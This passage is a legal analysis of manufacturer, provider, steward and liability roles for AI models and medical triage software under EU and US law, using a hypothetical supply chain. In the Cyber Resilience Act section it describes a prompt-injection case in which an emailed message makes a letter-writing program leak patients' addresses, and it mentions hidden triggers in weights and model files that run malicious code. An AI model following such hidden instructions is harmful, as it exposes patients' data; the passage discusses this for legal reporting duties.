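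The exemption doesn't remove G's duties under the AI Act. A device that qualifies as in-house doesn't need a notified body's assessment, so it may fall outside the Act's high-risk category for regulated products. But Annex III separately lists emergency patient triage as high-risk, and G would be putting its own system into service.

### Significant software changes in the EU

Manufacturers also change their own devices, and the existing certificate may not cover the changed version. The best-known guidance on this is MDCG 2020-3, from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which consists of representatives of the member states. The group's documents are not legally binding (MDCG, 2018).

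The guidance MDCG 2020-3 applies only to manufacturers who still sell devices under certificates from the directives that preceded the Regulation, as OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2020-3* explains. They can do this until 2027 or 2028, depending on the device, if they don't significantly change its design or intended purpose. After a significant change, the device needs full certification under the Regulation before the manufacturer can ship it again. The guidance has a main flowchart and four others, including one for software.

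If F had such an older device, a patch that closed a security hole without adding any function would not normally be significant. A new algorithm for calculating the priority score would be significant, because it changes the result the nurse acts on. Replacing the language model that produces the score would be significant for the same reason, even if the screen did not change.

For devices with certificates under the Regulation itself, the procedures agreed between the manufacturer and its notified body determine which changes need review. The Regulation's rules on device identifiers also give some indication of which changes are significant. Software needs a new product identifier if a modification changes its original performance, safety, intended use or interpretation of data. The Regulation's examples include new or modified algorithms. Bug fixes and security patches need only a new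 version identifier. These rules concern traceability, so a change that requires a new identifier does not automatically require a new certificate.

Manufacturers have little other guidance. Ampovska cites research that found no clear criteria for software updates in the Regulation, and another study in which industry experts called the EU approach "not fit for purpose" for AI that keeps learning. Schnurr still suggests that the Commission's future AI Act guidelines could use the method of MDCG 2020-3, with its flowchart and examples of significant and non-significant changes. That seems sensible, although the examples are meant to protect a transitional arrangement and may be too strict for an AI system that its provider updates every month.

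### How the manufacturer compares with the AI Act's provider

For F's assistant, the manufacturer and the AI Act's provider are the same company. After a change, the two roles may fall to different organisations, because Article 16 applies to a change that may affect compliance, whereas the AI Act's test covers only a change that was unforeseen and did affect compliance or the purpose. A hospital that retrains a device could therefore take on a manufacturer's duties without becoming a provider, for example if the vendor had planned for that retraining in its AI Act assessment.

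In June 2025, the coordination group and the EU's AI Board published joint guidance that covers planned changes. According to Ampovska, they did not settle whether changes that the AI Act exempts because the provider planned them still require a new assessment under device law. F's retraining plan could therefore satisfy the AI Act, yet F might still have to take each update to its notified body under device law.

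On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed a revision of the EU device rules that may separate the two roles further. The proposal also amends the list of product laws in Annex I of the AI Act, as the title of the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* indicates. Medical devices would join machinery in the part of that list whose products are exempt from most of the Act. F's duties would then come mainly from device law, although the Commission could add AI requirements there. The proposal would also introduce a European version of the change plans that US law already allows.

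None of this is law yet. The European Parliament's health committee has adopted its position (Pharmazeutische Zeitung, *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*), which largely keeps the Commission's text (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (Redacción Médica, 2026) reports that the Parliament will vote in December 2026. The Parliament must then agree on a final text with the Council, which represents the member states.

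### Manufacturers and remanufacturers in the US

US law also starts from intended use, so A's general-purpose model is not a device there either. The law excludes some software that supports clinicians' decisions if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. F's assistant probably doesn't qualify for this exclusion, since a nurse in a busy emergency department has little time to check why a patient got a low score.

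The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines a manufacturer as anyone who designs, manufactures, fabricates, assembles or processes a finished device, including anyone who relabels, remanufactures or repacks one or develops its specifications. A software company that builds F's complete assistant under contract could therefore be a manufacturer alongside F, even though its name appears nowhere. The FDA's quality rules don't cover component makers, so they don't apply to A, C and E as long as those companies supply only a model or access to one.

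On 2 February 2026, the FDA replaced its quality system rule with one that incorporates the international standard ISO 13485. The standard's definition of a manufacturer resembles the European one because it refers to the person who makes a device available under their name. The FDA instead kept its activity-based definition, along with its definition of a remanufacturer, so the new rule left the allocation of roles essentially unchanged.

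A remanufacturer is anyone who processes, renovates, repackages, restores or does anything else to a finished device that significantly changes its performance, safety specifications or intended use, according to the definition quoted by the American Hospital Association (AHA). Servicing is repair or maintenance that returns a device to the original manufacturer's specifications. Reinstalling F's software after a crash is servicing. If G retrained the model and the scores changed significantly, G would be remanufacturing, even if it didn't sell the result.

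The FDA's *Remanufacturing of Medical Devices* (2024) gives guidance on this distinction and covers software that meets the definition of a device. The FDA says it meant to clarify its existing policy, not change it significantly. According to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Remanufacturing of Medical Devices*, the definitions are the same for software and hardware, but the method for deciding whether a change is remanufacturing may differ.

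Remanufacturers are subject to FDA investigations and inspections (Craven, *FDA issues long-awaited device remanufacturing guidance*, 2024). But the agency still generally defers enforcement against independent companies that only service devices (Morgan Lewis, *FDA Clarifies Distinction Between Device Remanufacturing and Servicing in Final Guidance*, 2024).

A manufacturer that builds a device on another company's language model can't inspect or control a central component. The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI in devices in November 2024 and generative AI for mental health in November 2025, but its advice did not change who the manufacturer is. Under the FDA's older guidance on off-the-shelf software, a manufacturer that uses such software gives up control over the software's life cycle but remains responsible for the device's safety and effectiveness.

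### When a change needs a new US submission

Most moderate-risk devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, even by improving them, or for a major change in intended use.

In its 2017 guidance on software changes, the FDA breaks this into a series of questions. A change made only to strengthen cybersecurity, or only to return the device to its cleared specification, usually needs no new submission. For other changes, the manufacturer asks whether the change creates or alters a risk of significant harm, whether it requires a new safeguard against such harm, and whether it could significantly affect clinical function or performance related to the intended use. A "yes" to any of these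 normally means a new 510(k). If none is needed, the manufacturer keeps its reasoning on file.

Filing new marketing applications for changes would be slow for AI that a manufacturer retrains several times a year. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review future changes together with the device. The manufacturer can then make each covered change without a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Plans are available for 510(k) devices, new types of device (the De Novo route) and high-risk devices that need premarket approval.

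A predetermined change control plan has three parts: the planned modifications; the methods for developing, validating and implementing them; and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current version of the guidance. For F, a usable plan might cover retraining on new emergency records of the same kind, with a fixed test set and minimum scores. The plan can also allow different updates at different hospitals.

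A plan for replacing the base model is harder to write, because F may not know which model will come next or how it will fail. The wording "F may use any newer model" is almost certainly too vague. F has a better chance if it limits the plan to successors from a named supplier, keeps the inputs and outputs the same and commits to a demanding test before release.

### A worked case: F's supplier replaces the base model

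Suppose E tells F that it will replace the model behind its API in three months. F tests both models on the same 2,000 past emergency patients, 200 of whom needed urgent care. G sees 40,000 emergency patients a year, and the same proportion need urgent care. All the figures are invented.

| Result | Old model | New model | New model with a lower cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent patients caught, out of 200 | 184 (92%) | 174 (87%) | 186 (93%) |
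| Other patients rated correctly, out of 1,800 | 1,530 (85%) | 1,656 (92%) | 1,566 (87%) |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| Urgent patients missed at G per year | 320 | 520 | 280 |

E could truthfully advertise the new model as more accurate, but at the old cut-off it would miss 200 more urgent patients a year at G alone. Some of the difference could be chance, because the test included only 200 urgent patients. However, the legal tests depend on what the change could do, so F can't wait until it is certain of the effect.

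F must file, on both sides of the Atlantic. E supplies a component and G only uses the device.

In the EU, F updates its risk management file, clinical evaluation and technical documentation, and takes the change to its notified body before release. It also registers a new product identifier because the assistant's performance has changed. If the assistant were an older device under the transitional rules, the new model would very probably count as a significant change, and F would need full certification before releasing it. Once the AI Act's rules apply to medical devices, F would also need a new conformity assessment under that Act, unless it had planned for the replacement or unless the revision had moved devices out of most of the Act.

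In the US, F needs a new 510(k) if it has no change control plan, because it has replaced the component that produces the score, even though lowering the cut-off makes the product safer. Suppose the FDA has instead authorised a plan that covers this replacement and requires the assistant to identify at least 90% of urgent patients and rate at least 83% of the others correctly. The new model fails at the old cut-off but passes at the lower one. F can then release it without a new submission, provided the plan allows F to adjust the cut-off and F chose the new value using different patients from those in the test.

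F is in a worse position if E switches models without notice and F finds out from a nurse's complaint. F then has a device in use that doesn't match its documentation. Under the EU Regulation, F must immediately correct, withdraw or recall the device and inform its distributors. If the risk is serious, F must also inform the authorities and its notified body. In the US, if F makes a correction to reduce a risk to health, it must report the correction within ten working days of starting it.

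Read literally, Article 16 could apply to E, just as the AI Act's rule on substantial modification could. But F's quality system must cover the selection and control of suppliers, so F is already responsible under the Regulation for dealing with this risk. Article 23 supports that view. Under it, an item counts as a device itself if its maker intends it specifically to replace part of a device and it significantly changes the device's performance or safety. E's new general-purpose model doesn't meet that test, but a model that E sold as an upgrade for F's triage assistant would, making E a manufacturer too.

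## Manufacturers and open-source stewards under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU's general law on the security of software and connected hardware. It applies to most software that companies supply in the EU, but not to Firm F's triage assistant, because it excludes medical devices, which have their own security requirements. Unlike the AI Act, it also creates a role, the open-source steward, for organisations that look after free software without selling it.

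The Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning software or hardware whose intended or foreseeable use includes a data connection to a device or network. Components sold separately are also covered. On 27 July 2026 the Commission issued guidance on the Act with 67 practical examples, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The guidance is not binding.

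### Weights, inference programs and APIs

Inference programs load a model's weights and compute its answers. Those that users install on their own computers are plainly software, and almost all of them can connect to a network. If the weights come with the program, they are part of the same product.

Weights on their own are harder to classify. The Act defines software as consisting of "computer code" (*The Cyber Resilience Act*, cyberresilienceact.eu), and a file of weights normally contains numbers, not instructions. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) likewise distinguishes weights from source code because they are produced by training rather than written by people. On this reading, bare weights are data and fall outside the Act.

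The argument for including weights is that they largely determine what the finished program does, and an attacker can hide a trigger in them. Some model files also contain code. *AI in every product*, by the law firm CMS, cites security researchers who found around 100 models on a large repository that run malicious code as soon as someone loads them. Files like these contain software even on the narrow definition.

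The guidance doesn't appear to settle whether the Act covers weights. Two law firms' summaries of the final text, Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) and Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, mention no position on weights, and Orrick reports that the Commission may address the overlap with the AI Act later. A company that sells weights would be wise to assume that the Act covers them, and the rest of this section assumes the same.

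Addleshaw Goddard explain that software that runs remotely and that the user only accesses is not a product with digital elements, so Reseller E's API is outside the Act. The Act would cover the API if E also offered a phone app that sends questions to it. Under recital 11 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a remote service counts as part of a product if the product's manufacturer developed the service and the product needs it to perform one of its functions.

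Suppose F also sells a desktop program that uses E's API to write appointment letters. The program is not a medical device. E developed the API service independently, so the service isn't part of F's product, but F must still check that relying on it is safe.

### Rebranding, modifying and integrating

The Act keeps the general definition of a manufacturer, so F is the manufacturer of the whole letter program. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the guidance treats anyone who assembles components into a new product under their own name as its manufacturer, even if they bought or adapted the components.

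If F ships Lab A's open-weight model inside the program, F doesn't have to make the model compliant as a separate product, but it must exercise due diligence. The European Union suggests checking whether a component has a CE marking, receives regular security updates or appears in vulnerability databases, or running extra security tests. The first three checks may reveal little about a model that someone published once and never updated, so F would probably have to rely on testing.

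Under Article 21, an importer or distributor becomes the manufacturer if it places a product on the market under its own name or trademark, or substantially modifies one already on the market. Article 21 applies to every product the Cyber Resilience Act covers, whereas the AI Act's rule on names applies only to high-risk systems. If E sold C's model as a download, packaged with an inference program under E's brand, E would be the manufacturer even if it changed nothing. It would need a risk assessment, technical documentation and a CE marking, and would have to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. E has none of these duties while it sells the same model under the same brand through an API.

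Under Article 22, anyone else who substantially modifies a product and makes it available on the market counts as a manufacturer (Better Regulation, *Article 22 Other cases in which obligations of manufacturers apply*, 2024). Both conditions must hold. If Hospital G retrained the model in F's letter program for its own staff, it wouldn't become a manufacturer, because it wouldn't be supplying the result to anyone.

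The modifier's duties cover only the part that the modification affects, unless the change affects the security of the whole product. The original manufacturer remains responsible for the rest. This limit appears in Article 22 but not in Article 21, which covers importers and distributors. Addleshaw Goddard describes the limit without distinguishing between the two articles, so the Commission may apply it to importers and distributors as well, though the wording of Article 21 gives them less protection.

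The limit works well for a self-contained addition, such as a module that imports a new file format, but it is much less useful for models. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter, which leaves no separate part to assess. An adapter is a separate file, but it can influence every answer. If the letter program lets its model open files and send emails, a flaw in the adapter could expose everything the program can access.

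### When a free model counts as commercial

The Act applies only to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, and it is lenient towards free and open-source software. To qualify, the developer must share the source code openly, under a licence that lets everyone use, change and redistribute the software. The recitals and Orrick's summary of the guidance give these results:

| Arrangement for open-source software | Is it on the market? |
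| --- | --- |
| The publisher charges for the software itself | Yes |
| The publisher uses free software to make money from other products or services | It can be |
| Users must hand over personal data for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability | It can be |
| The publisher offers a free version alongside an almost identical paid one | Only the paid version |
| Users may buy support, training or consultancy separately | No |
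| The publisher accepts donations, even above its costs | No, unless donating is in effect the price of access |
| Someone contributes code to a project that others control | No, not on the contributor's part |

Regular releases do not by themselves make an activity commercial. A hobbyist who uploads a new merged model every week and advertises a consultancy would therefore probably fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, provided the models qualify as open-source software.

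A lab that publishes its model's weights but keeps its training code and data private has arguably shared no source code. The model could qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption, which requires published weights, and still not meet the Cyber Resilience Act's definition of open-source software. The ordinary test of commercial activity would then apply, and a company that gives away a model to promote its business could be a manufacturer.

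It is reasonable to argue that weights serve as a model's source code, because developers modify the model by changing them. But *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* reports no consensus on whether standard open-source licences can govern weights. Under the definition, a lab that insists weights are not code strengthens its case for being outside the Act, but weakens its claim to the Act's open-source rules if a court decides that it is inside.

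Under recital 20, Platform B does not make products available on the market merely by hosting them on an open repository. It would be a distributor only if it supplied the software itself in the course of a commercial activity, for example by selling a curated collection of models for companies to install.

### Who could be a model's steward

An open-source steward is an organisation, other than the manufacturer, that provides sustained support for developing specific open-source products intended for commercial use and ensures that they remain viable. According to the compliance guide CRA Experts, a steward must maintain a policy on disclosing vulnerabilities, report any actively exploited vulnerabilities it learns of, and cooperate with the authorities. It doesn't carry out a conformity assessment or sign a declaration of conformity, and it is not allowed to affix the CE marking.

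The usual examples of open-source stewards are the Apache, Eclipse and Linux foundations. A foundation that governed an open model's development and published corrected versions would fit the role well. Companies can be stewards too, because the European Union also counts entities that develop and publish open-source software in a business context as stewards.

Lab A could therefore be the steward of its own model if it keeps maintaining the model and does not monetise it. The role fits less well if A publishes the weights once and moves on to the next model. Supporting a whole family of models may not be enough, because the definition refers to "specific products" and a successor with new weights does not repair the old one.

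If Company C sold a premium clinical model and gave away a nearly identical one, it would be the manufacturer of the first and have a steward's duties for the second. If Developer D is an individual, D can't be a steward, because only legal persons qualify. D's free model would then fall outside the Act, even if D also sold a paid version.

B is a borderline case. The recitals list hosting software as a form of sustained support, but a platform that accepts anyone's uploads hardly ensures the viability of each model. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* lists this as an unresolved industry concern, because the Commission's final text doesn't exempt organisations that provide only incidental support.

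### Fine-tuning and merging as substantial modifications

A change to a product already on the market is substantial if it affects compliance with the Act's essential cybersecurity requirements or alters the intended purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product. The recitals add the condition that the manufacturer did not foresee the change in its initial risk assessment. The consultancy Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the test is the change's effect on cybersecurity risk, not its size. The amount of training compute therefore has no bearing on whether a change is substantial.

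In an article on the March 2026 draft guidance, Addleshaw Goddard suggest considering whether a software update introduces new threat vectors (ways in for an attacker), enables new attack scenarios, or changes the likelihood or impact of attacks already identified. The test in the final guidance still depends on whether an update creates new or increased risks that the original assessment did not foresee. The guidance's examples include a security update that materially alters data flows or adds an interface that outsiders can reach.

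The recitals give simpler examples. Fixing a known vulnerability or adding a language to the user interface is normally not a substantial modification. Adding a new input element to an application can be, because the manufacturer must make sure that the program checks what users enter there.

Applied to the two modified models in the chain, the test gives these results:

| Question | C's clinical fine-tune | D's merge |
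| --- | --- | --- |
| New threat vectors? | Probably not, since the model accepts the same inputs | Probably not, for the same reason |
| New attack scenarios? | Yes, if an attacker can extract patient details from the training text | Yes, if the second parent contains a hidden trigger |
| Changed likelihood or impact? | Quite possibly, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards | Unknown until D tests the merged model |

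CMS calls fine-tuning "a strong indicator" of substantial modification. That seems right for C, which trained on sensitive text, but too broad as a general rule, because fine-tuning a model on public recipes to shorten its answers might not affect security.

The test is also narrower than it first appears, because cybersecurity here concerns the availability, authenticity, integrity and confidentiality of data and functions. If C's training made the model recommend the wrong dose more often, that would be dangerous but not a cybersecurity risk, unless an attacker could cause the errors. C's change could still be substantial because it gives a general model a clinical purpose, unless A's assessment had already covered adaptation for medicine.

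All this assumes that A's model was already on the market. If A gave it away as open-source software without monetising it, there was no earlier placing on the market, and the definition of substantial modification doesn't apply. C would then be a manufacturer only if it supplied its own version commercially, in which case it would be responsible for the whole model, not just the part it changed. How C and D make money may therefore matter more than what they did to the weights.

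### Duties in force since September 2026

The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, and most of its obligations apply from 11 December 2027. The reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). They also cover products that were on the market before then, so companies already need to know which of them is the manufacturer.

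Suppose an attacker emails a clinic a message with hidden instructions, and F's letter program follows them and sends out patients' addresses. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems broad enough to include a model's tendency to follow such instructions. Once F becomes aware of the attack, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix is available. All three go to the national incident response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, through a single platform.

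F becomes aware when an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. The platform doesn't yet record that moment (cyberresilienceact.eu, *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance*, 2026), so F should keep its own record of when the time limit began.

If F's program contained C's model and the weakness came from C's training, F would still have to report the attack, because the attacker exploited the weakness in F's own product. F would also have to tell C about the weakness, unless C already knew. If C had abandoned the model, F would have nobody to tell, but would still have to deal with the weakness during the support period. F's reporting duty continues after that period ends. CMS put the maximum fine for breaches of the Act at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover.

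## Who pays for damage under the EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually known as the Product Liability Directive, lets people claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. Suppose Firm F's triage assistant gives a low priority to a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and she waits four hours and suffers permanent kidney damage. She could seek compensation under the directive, whereas fines under the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act would not compensate her. The directive has its own definition of a manufacturer, so a company can be liable as one without being a provider under the AI Act.

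### What changes in December 2026

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces one from 1985, under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The new directive covers software explicitly. According to its recitals, this includes AI systems and software that customers use through the cloud, and any provider of an AI system under the AI Act counts as a manufacturer.

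The new rules apply to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still apply to earlier ones. It is unclear which rules cover a model that Lab A released in 2025 and someone downloads in 2027. If every copy is a separate product, as under general product law, the new rules apply to the 2027 copy. If only the model's first release counts, as the Commission assumes under the AI Act, the 1985 rules apply.

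Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used solely for work, and loss of private data. Hospital G therefore can't recover its own losses, and a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool can't claim either. Hacker and Holweg note that such claims fall under national law, where the claimant usually has to prove fault.

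The patient must still prove that the assistant was defective and that the defect harmed her. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A wrong score is not automatically a defect. In the tests described earlier, F's assistant missed 8% of urgent patients even before E replaced the model, and a court would have to decide whether the public is entitled to expect better. The court must presume a defect, however, if F broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, for example by releasing a new model without the review that device law requires. It must also presume a defect if F fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. F can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

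The Directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, dated the German parliament's vote to 8 October, and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) confirmed that week that the law had passed. The German rules cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported that Austria's consultation on a draft ended on 12 November and that five days before the deadline the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Until Austria passes its law, a patient there would have to use the old one, because a patient normally can't rely on a directive directly against a private company. Courts must interpret the old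 law in line with the Directive as far as the law's wording allows.

### The companies a patient can sue

The first party Article 8 lists as liable is the manufacturer of the defective product, here F, which developed the assistant and sells it under its own name. F is also liable for a defective component that was integrated into the assistant under F's control. F itself connected the assistant to Reseller E's API, so it can't defeat the patient's claim by blaming E or Company C.

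The manufacturer of the defective component is liable alongside F. Components can be intangible, and they include "related services", which are digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. E's API is a related service because the assistant can't score anyone without it. If C's clinical training caused the low score, C is also liable, as the maker of the model. A is not liable if the model it released did not have the defect.

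Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service also counts as its manufacturer. This could apply to C, which retrained A's model, or to G if it retrained F's assistant.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue its importer and its authorised representative. If neither exists in the EU, she can sue a fulfilment service provider, such as a warehouse that stores and ships the product. A distributor is liable only if she can't identify any of these businesses in the EU, asks the distributor for a name, and doesn't get one within a month. The distributor can also answer by naming the distributor that supplied it.

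The distributor rule also covers online platforms on which consumers buy from traders, but only if the platform presents the product in a way that would lead an average consumer to think that the platform, or someone acting under its authority, was the supplier. An app store that promotes another company's health chatbot as the store's own could be covered.

| Party | Position in the patient's claim | Liable? |
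| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab A | Maker of the original model | Only if that model was already defective |
| Platform B | Host | Probably not |
| Company C | Maker of the retrained model | Yes, if it supplied the model commercially |
| Developer D | None, since F's assistant doesn't use the merged model | No |
| Reseller E | Supplier of a component under its own brand | Very probably |
| Firm F | Manufacturer of the assistant | Yes |
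| Hospital G | User | Not as a manufacturer, unless it substantially modified the assistant |

The patient may still have a claim against G under national medical liability law if the nurse should have noticed how ill she was. That doesn't help F, because Article 13 does not let a court reduce a manufacturer's liability on the ground that a third party contributed to the harm. F could argue that the nurse's decision broke the causal link. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) warns that causation can be hard to establish when software only prompts a person to act, and how this is handled depends on national law.

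### Who imports a downloaded model

The Directive's importer role covers AI models as well as systems, if a model counts as a product, whereas the AI Act's importer role covers only systems. But an importer must supply the product commercially, and a download often involves no EU supplier.

If A offers its model to EU customers on its own website, A places it on the market and there is no importer. If A doesn't target the EU and G downloads the model for its own use, there is also no importer, because G hasn't supplied it to anyone. But if an EU company then copies the model to its own site to attract customers, that company probably makes the first commercial supply and becomes the importer. It would then be liable for the model's defects, even though it didn't train the model and has no role under the AI Act.

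B is probably not a fulfilment service provider, even though it stores files and sends them to users. The definition refers to warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching, and excludes postal and parcel services, which suggests that the legislators had physical goods in mind. A court could interpret "warehousing" broadly enough to cover a server, but B would then be liable for any commercially supplied model from a non-EU developer with no importer or representative in the EU.

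A cloud firm that sells access to A's model is more exposed to liability because it supplies the model commercially, which makes it at least a distributor. If A has no importer or representative in the EU, the cloud firm may have to pay for the damage. It could not avoid this by naming A, because A is neither established in the EU nor itself a distributor.

The authorised representative therefore takes on a much larger financial risk under the Directive than under the AI Act. The Directive's recitals refer to representatives appointed for specified tasks under EU legislation, which seems to include one whom A appoints under Article 54 of the AI Act. If so, a company that agreed to keep A's documents could be liable, without fault, for injuries that A's model causes. If A qualifies for the AI Act's open-source exemption and appoints nobody, an injured person has one fewer defendant in the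 EU.

### Free and open-source models

The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under its recitals, uploading software to an open repository doesn't normally count as commercial supply, but charging for the software does. The Cyber Resilience Act makes much the same distinction.

D is therefore probably safe from liability if it publishes merged models as a hobby. A company that publishes a model to promote its paid services is in a weaker position, because supplying a model for free can still be commercial. The recitals also describe open-source software as having openly shared source code, so it is again uncertain whether publishing the weights is enough to qualify.

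If C's model fell under the exclusion, the patient could not sue C under the Directive, but she could still sue F for the model's defect. F chose to build a commercial product on a free component, and C never placed anything on the market. A company that uses free models therefore can't use the Directive to recover the cost of a claim from the models' developers.

As under the Cyber Resilience Act, it is uncertain whether bare weights count as software. The Directive does not define software, and the recitals exclude information and "digital files as such". Hacker and Holweg nevertheless read the Directive as covering models. They are probably right about a model in use, because the weights determine what the program does. Whether the weights are software matters less once the model is part of F's assistant, since any intangible item can be a component.

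### Whether E sells software or a service

The Directive covers software that a company supplies as a service over the internet, but not services themselves. The European Law Institute, a non-profit organisation for legal research, suggests asking who uses the software: if a company provides software for others to use, it supplies a product, but if it uses the software itself to do something for a customer, it supplies a service. The institute proposes four criteria:

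- who chooses this software over other ways of doing the task;
- who decides when and how often it runs;
- who enters the data or instructions; and
- who is mainly responsible for checking the output.

E's API is a product under this test. F chose it, F's program and G's nurses decide when it runs and what goes into it, and E never looks at the answers. The result might differ if E's own clinicians received each patient's record, ran the model during office hours and sent back a score they had checked, because E would then be selling medical advice. But E might still be liable, because a digital service can also be a component of F's product if the assistant depends on it.

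The hospital is the user, standing between G and the patient. In one of the institute's examples, a hospital uses another company's AI to look for cancer, the AI misses cancer in a tissue sample, and the patient dies. The AI counts as a product when determining its developer's liability, but the hospital has supplied a service.

The institute offers these criteria only until the EU's Court of Justice rules on the question. The exclusion of information could still cause disputes. In *Krone*, the Court held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. Citing the exclusion, Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer’s liability for continuous product learning*, regards a chatbot that gives medical advice to someone with a fever as a contentious case. The European Law Institute would limit the exclusion to content that a system merely displays. If the system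 generates the advice, or its algorithm selects the wrong text from several, the institute treats the software as the cause of the harm. This reading is more convincing, since otherwise almost any language model could fall outside the Directive because its output is text. F's priority score is new output, so the exclusion shouldn't help F.

### Brands and the Court's rulings

E is probably not the provider of C's model under the AI Act, even though it sells the model under its own brand. The Product Liability Directive is stricter, because Article 4(10) makes a company a manufacturer if it presents itself as one by putting its name, trademark or other distinguishing feature on a product.

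The Court of Justice interpreted similar wording in the 1985 directive broadly. *Fennia v Philips* (2022) concerned a fire caused by a coffee machine that a Philips subsidiary had made. The machine carried the Philips and Saeco trademarks, both registered by Philips. The Court held that Philips was liable as a producer because it had allowed the subsidiary to use its marks, whether or not it had presented itself as the maker in any other way. Under the recitals to the new Directive, anyone who authorises a third party to put their name on a product also counts as a manufacturer.

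*Ford Italia* (2024) concerned an airbag that failed in a crash. Ford's German company had made the car, and Ford Italia had only distributed it. The Court held that a distributor that put no mark on the product still counts as a producer if its name matches the manufacturer's mark and it uses the match to appear responsible for the product's quality.

Under these rulings, E is very probably a manufacturer of the API for liability purposes. Naming C in its documentation may help E under the AI Act, but probably not here, since a second brand on the coffee machine didn't protect Philips. A company that sells F's assistant under its own brand would also be liable as a manufacturer, even if a contract left F responsible under device law, because under Article 15 a contract can't limit liability towards the injured person.

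Hospital G is in a better position if it only adds its logo to the login screen. Even if the logo made G an apparent manufacturer, G could rely on the defence that it neither placed the assistant on the market nor put it into service.

The rulings could also affect the original lab. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 required developers to begin the names of derived models with "Llama". If putting that name on a model counts as using the lab's brand with its permission, the lab could become an apparent manufacturer of versions it has never seen. The lab would answer that the name only identifies the model the developer started from. That seems a good argument if the developer's own name is just as prominent, though neither ruling dealt with a derived product. A lab that wants to avoid the question could ask developers to credit it in the documentation instead.

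### What counts as the manufacturer's control

Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control over a component or modification if it adds the component or makes the modification itself, or if it authorises or consents to someone else doing so. It also has control while it can supply software updates, directly or through another company.

Whether C's fine-tuning was within A's control affects the liability of both the original manufacturer, A, and the modifier, C. If it was, C does not become a manufacturer through Article 8(2), and A can't escape liability by proving that the defect arose after it released the model. If it wasn't, A can use that defence and C may be liable as the modifier.

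An open licence lets anyone modify the model, but that general permission probably doesn't count as A authorising each change. Under the directive's recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to the integration of a component merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or not prohibiting the component. These examples concern added components, but the reasoning fits modifications too. If a general licence were enough, every change it permitted would be within A's control, so Article 8(2) would never apply to those changes and A could be liable for dangerous versions made by strangers.

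A court will therefore probably look for consent to a particular change, or at least to changes by a particular partner. A licence could still reasonably be read as consent, since Article 4(5) uses the word "authorises" and a licence does authorise modification. A would also weaken its position if it presented C's version as part of its own range. In the recitals, a television manufacturer that advertises a video app as included is liable for the app even though the buyer has to download it from another company's website.

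Fine-tuning through an API is easier to classify because the vendor makes the modification itself or at least consents to it. The customer, who only supplies the data, would therefore not become a manufacturer by modifying the model. It could still become one by selling the result under its own name or building it into its own product.

E can update the model behind its API at any time, so it keeps control as long as the service runs. Control is harder to determine for A, which can publish a corrected model but can't replace the copies people have already downloaded. The update rule refers only to the ability to supply updates, not to install them, so read literally, A keeps control over its original model for as long as it can post a new file. The recitals limit this by excluding liability for a missing security update if its supply or installation was beyond the manufacturer's control.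 A also has no reliable way to correct C's version, because a patch for the original weights may not work on weights C has retrained.

Shortly before the Directive became law, a senior official at the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform complained that this concept of control ignored how companies develop and deploy software (Bertuzzi, 2024, *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*). He represented likely defendants, but the objection has some merit for open models, because a lab can do little about a faulty copy on someone else's server. It is much weaker for an API, where the vendor can correct the fault for every customer at once.

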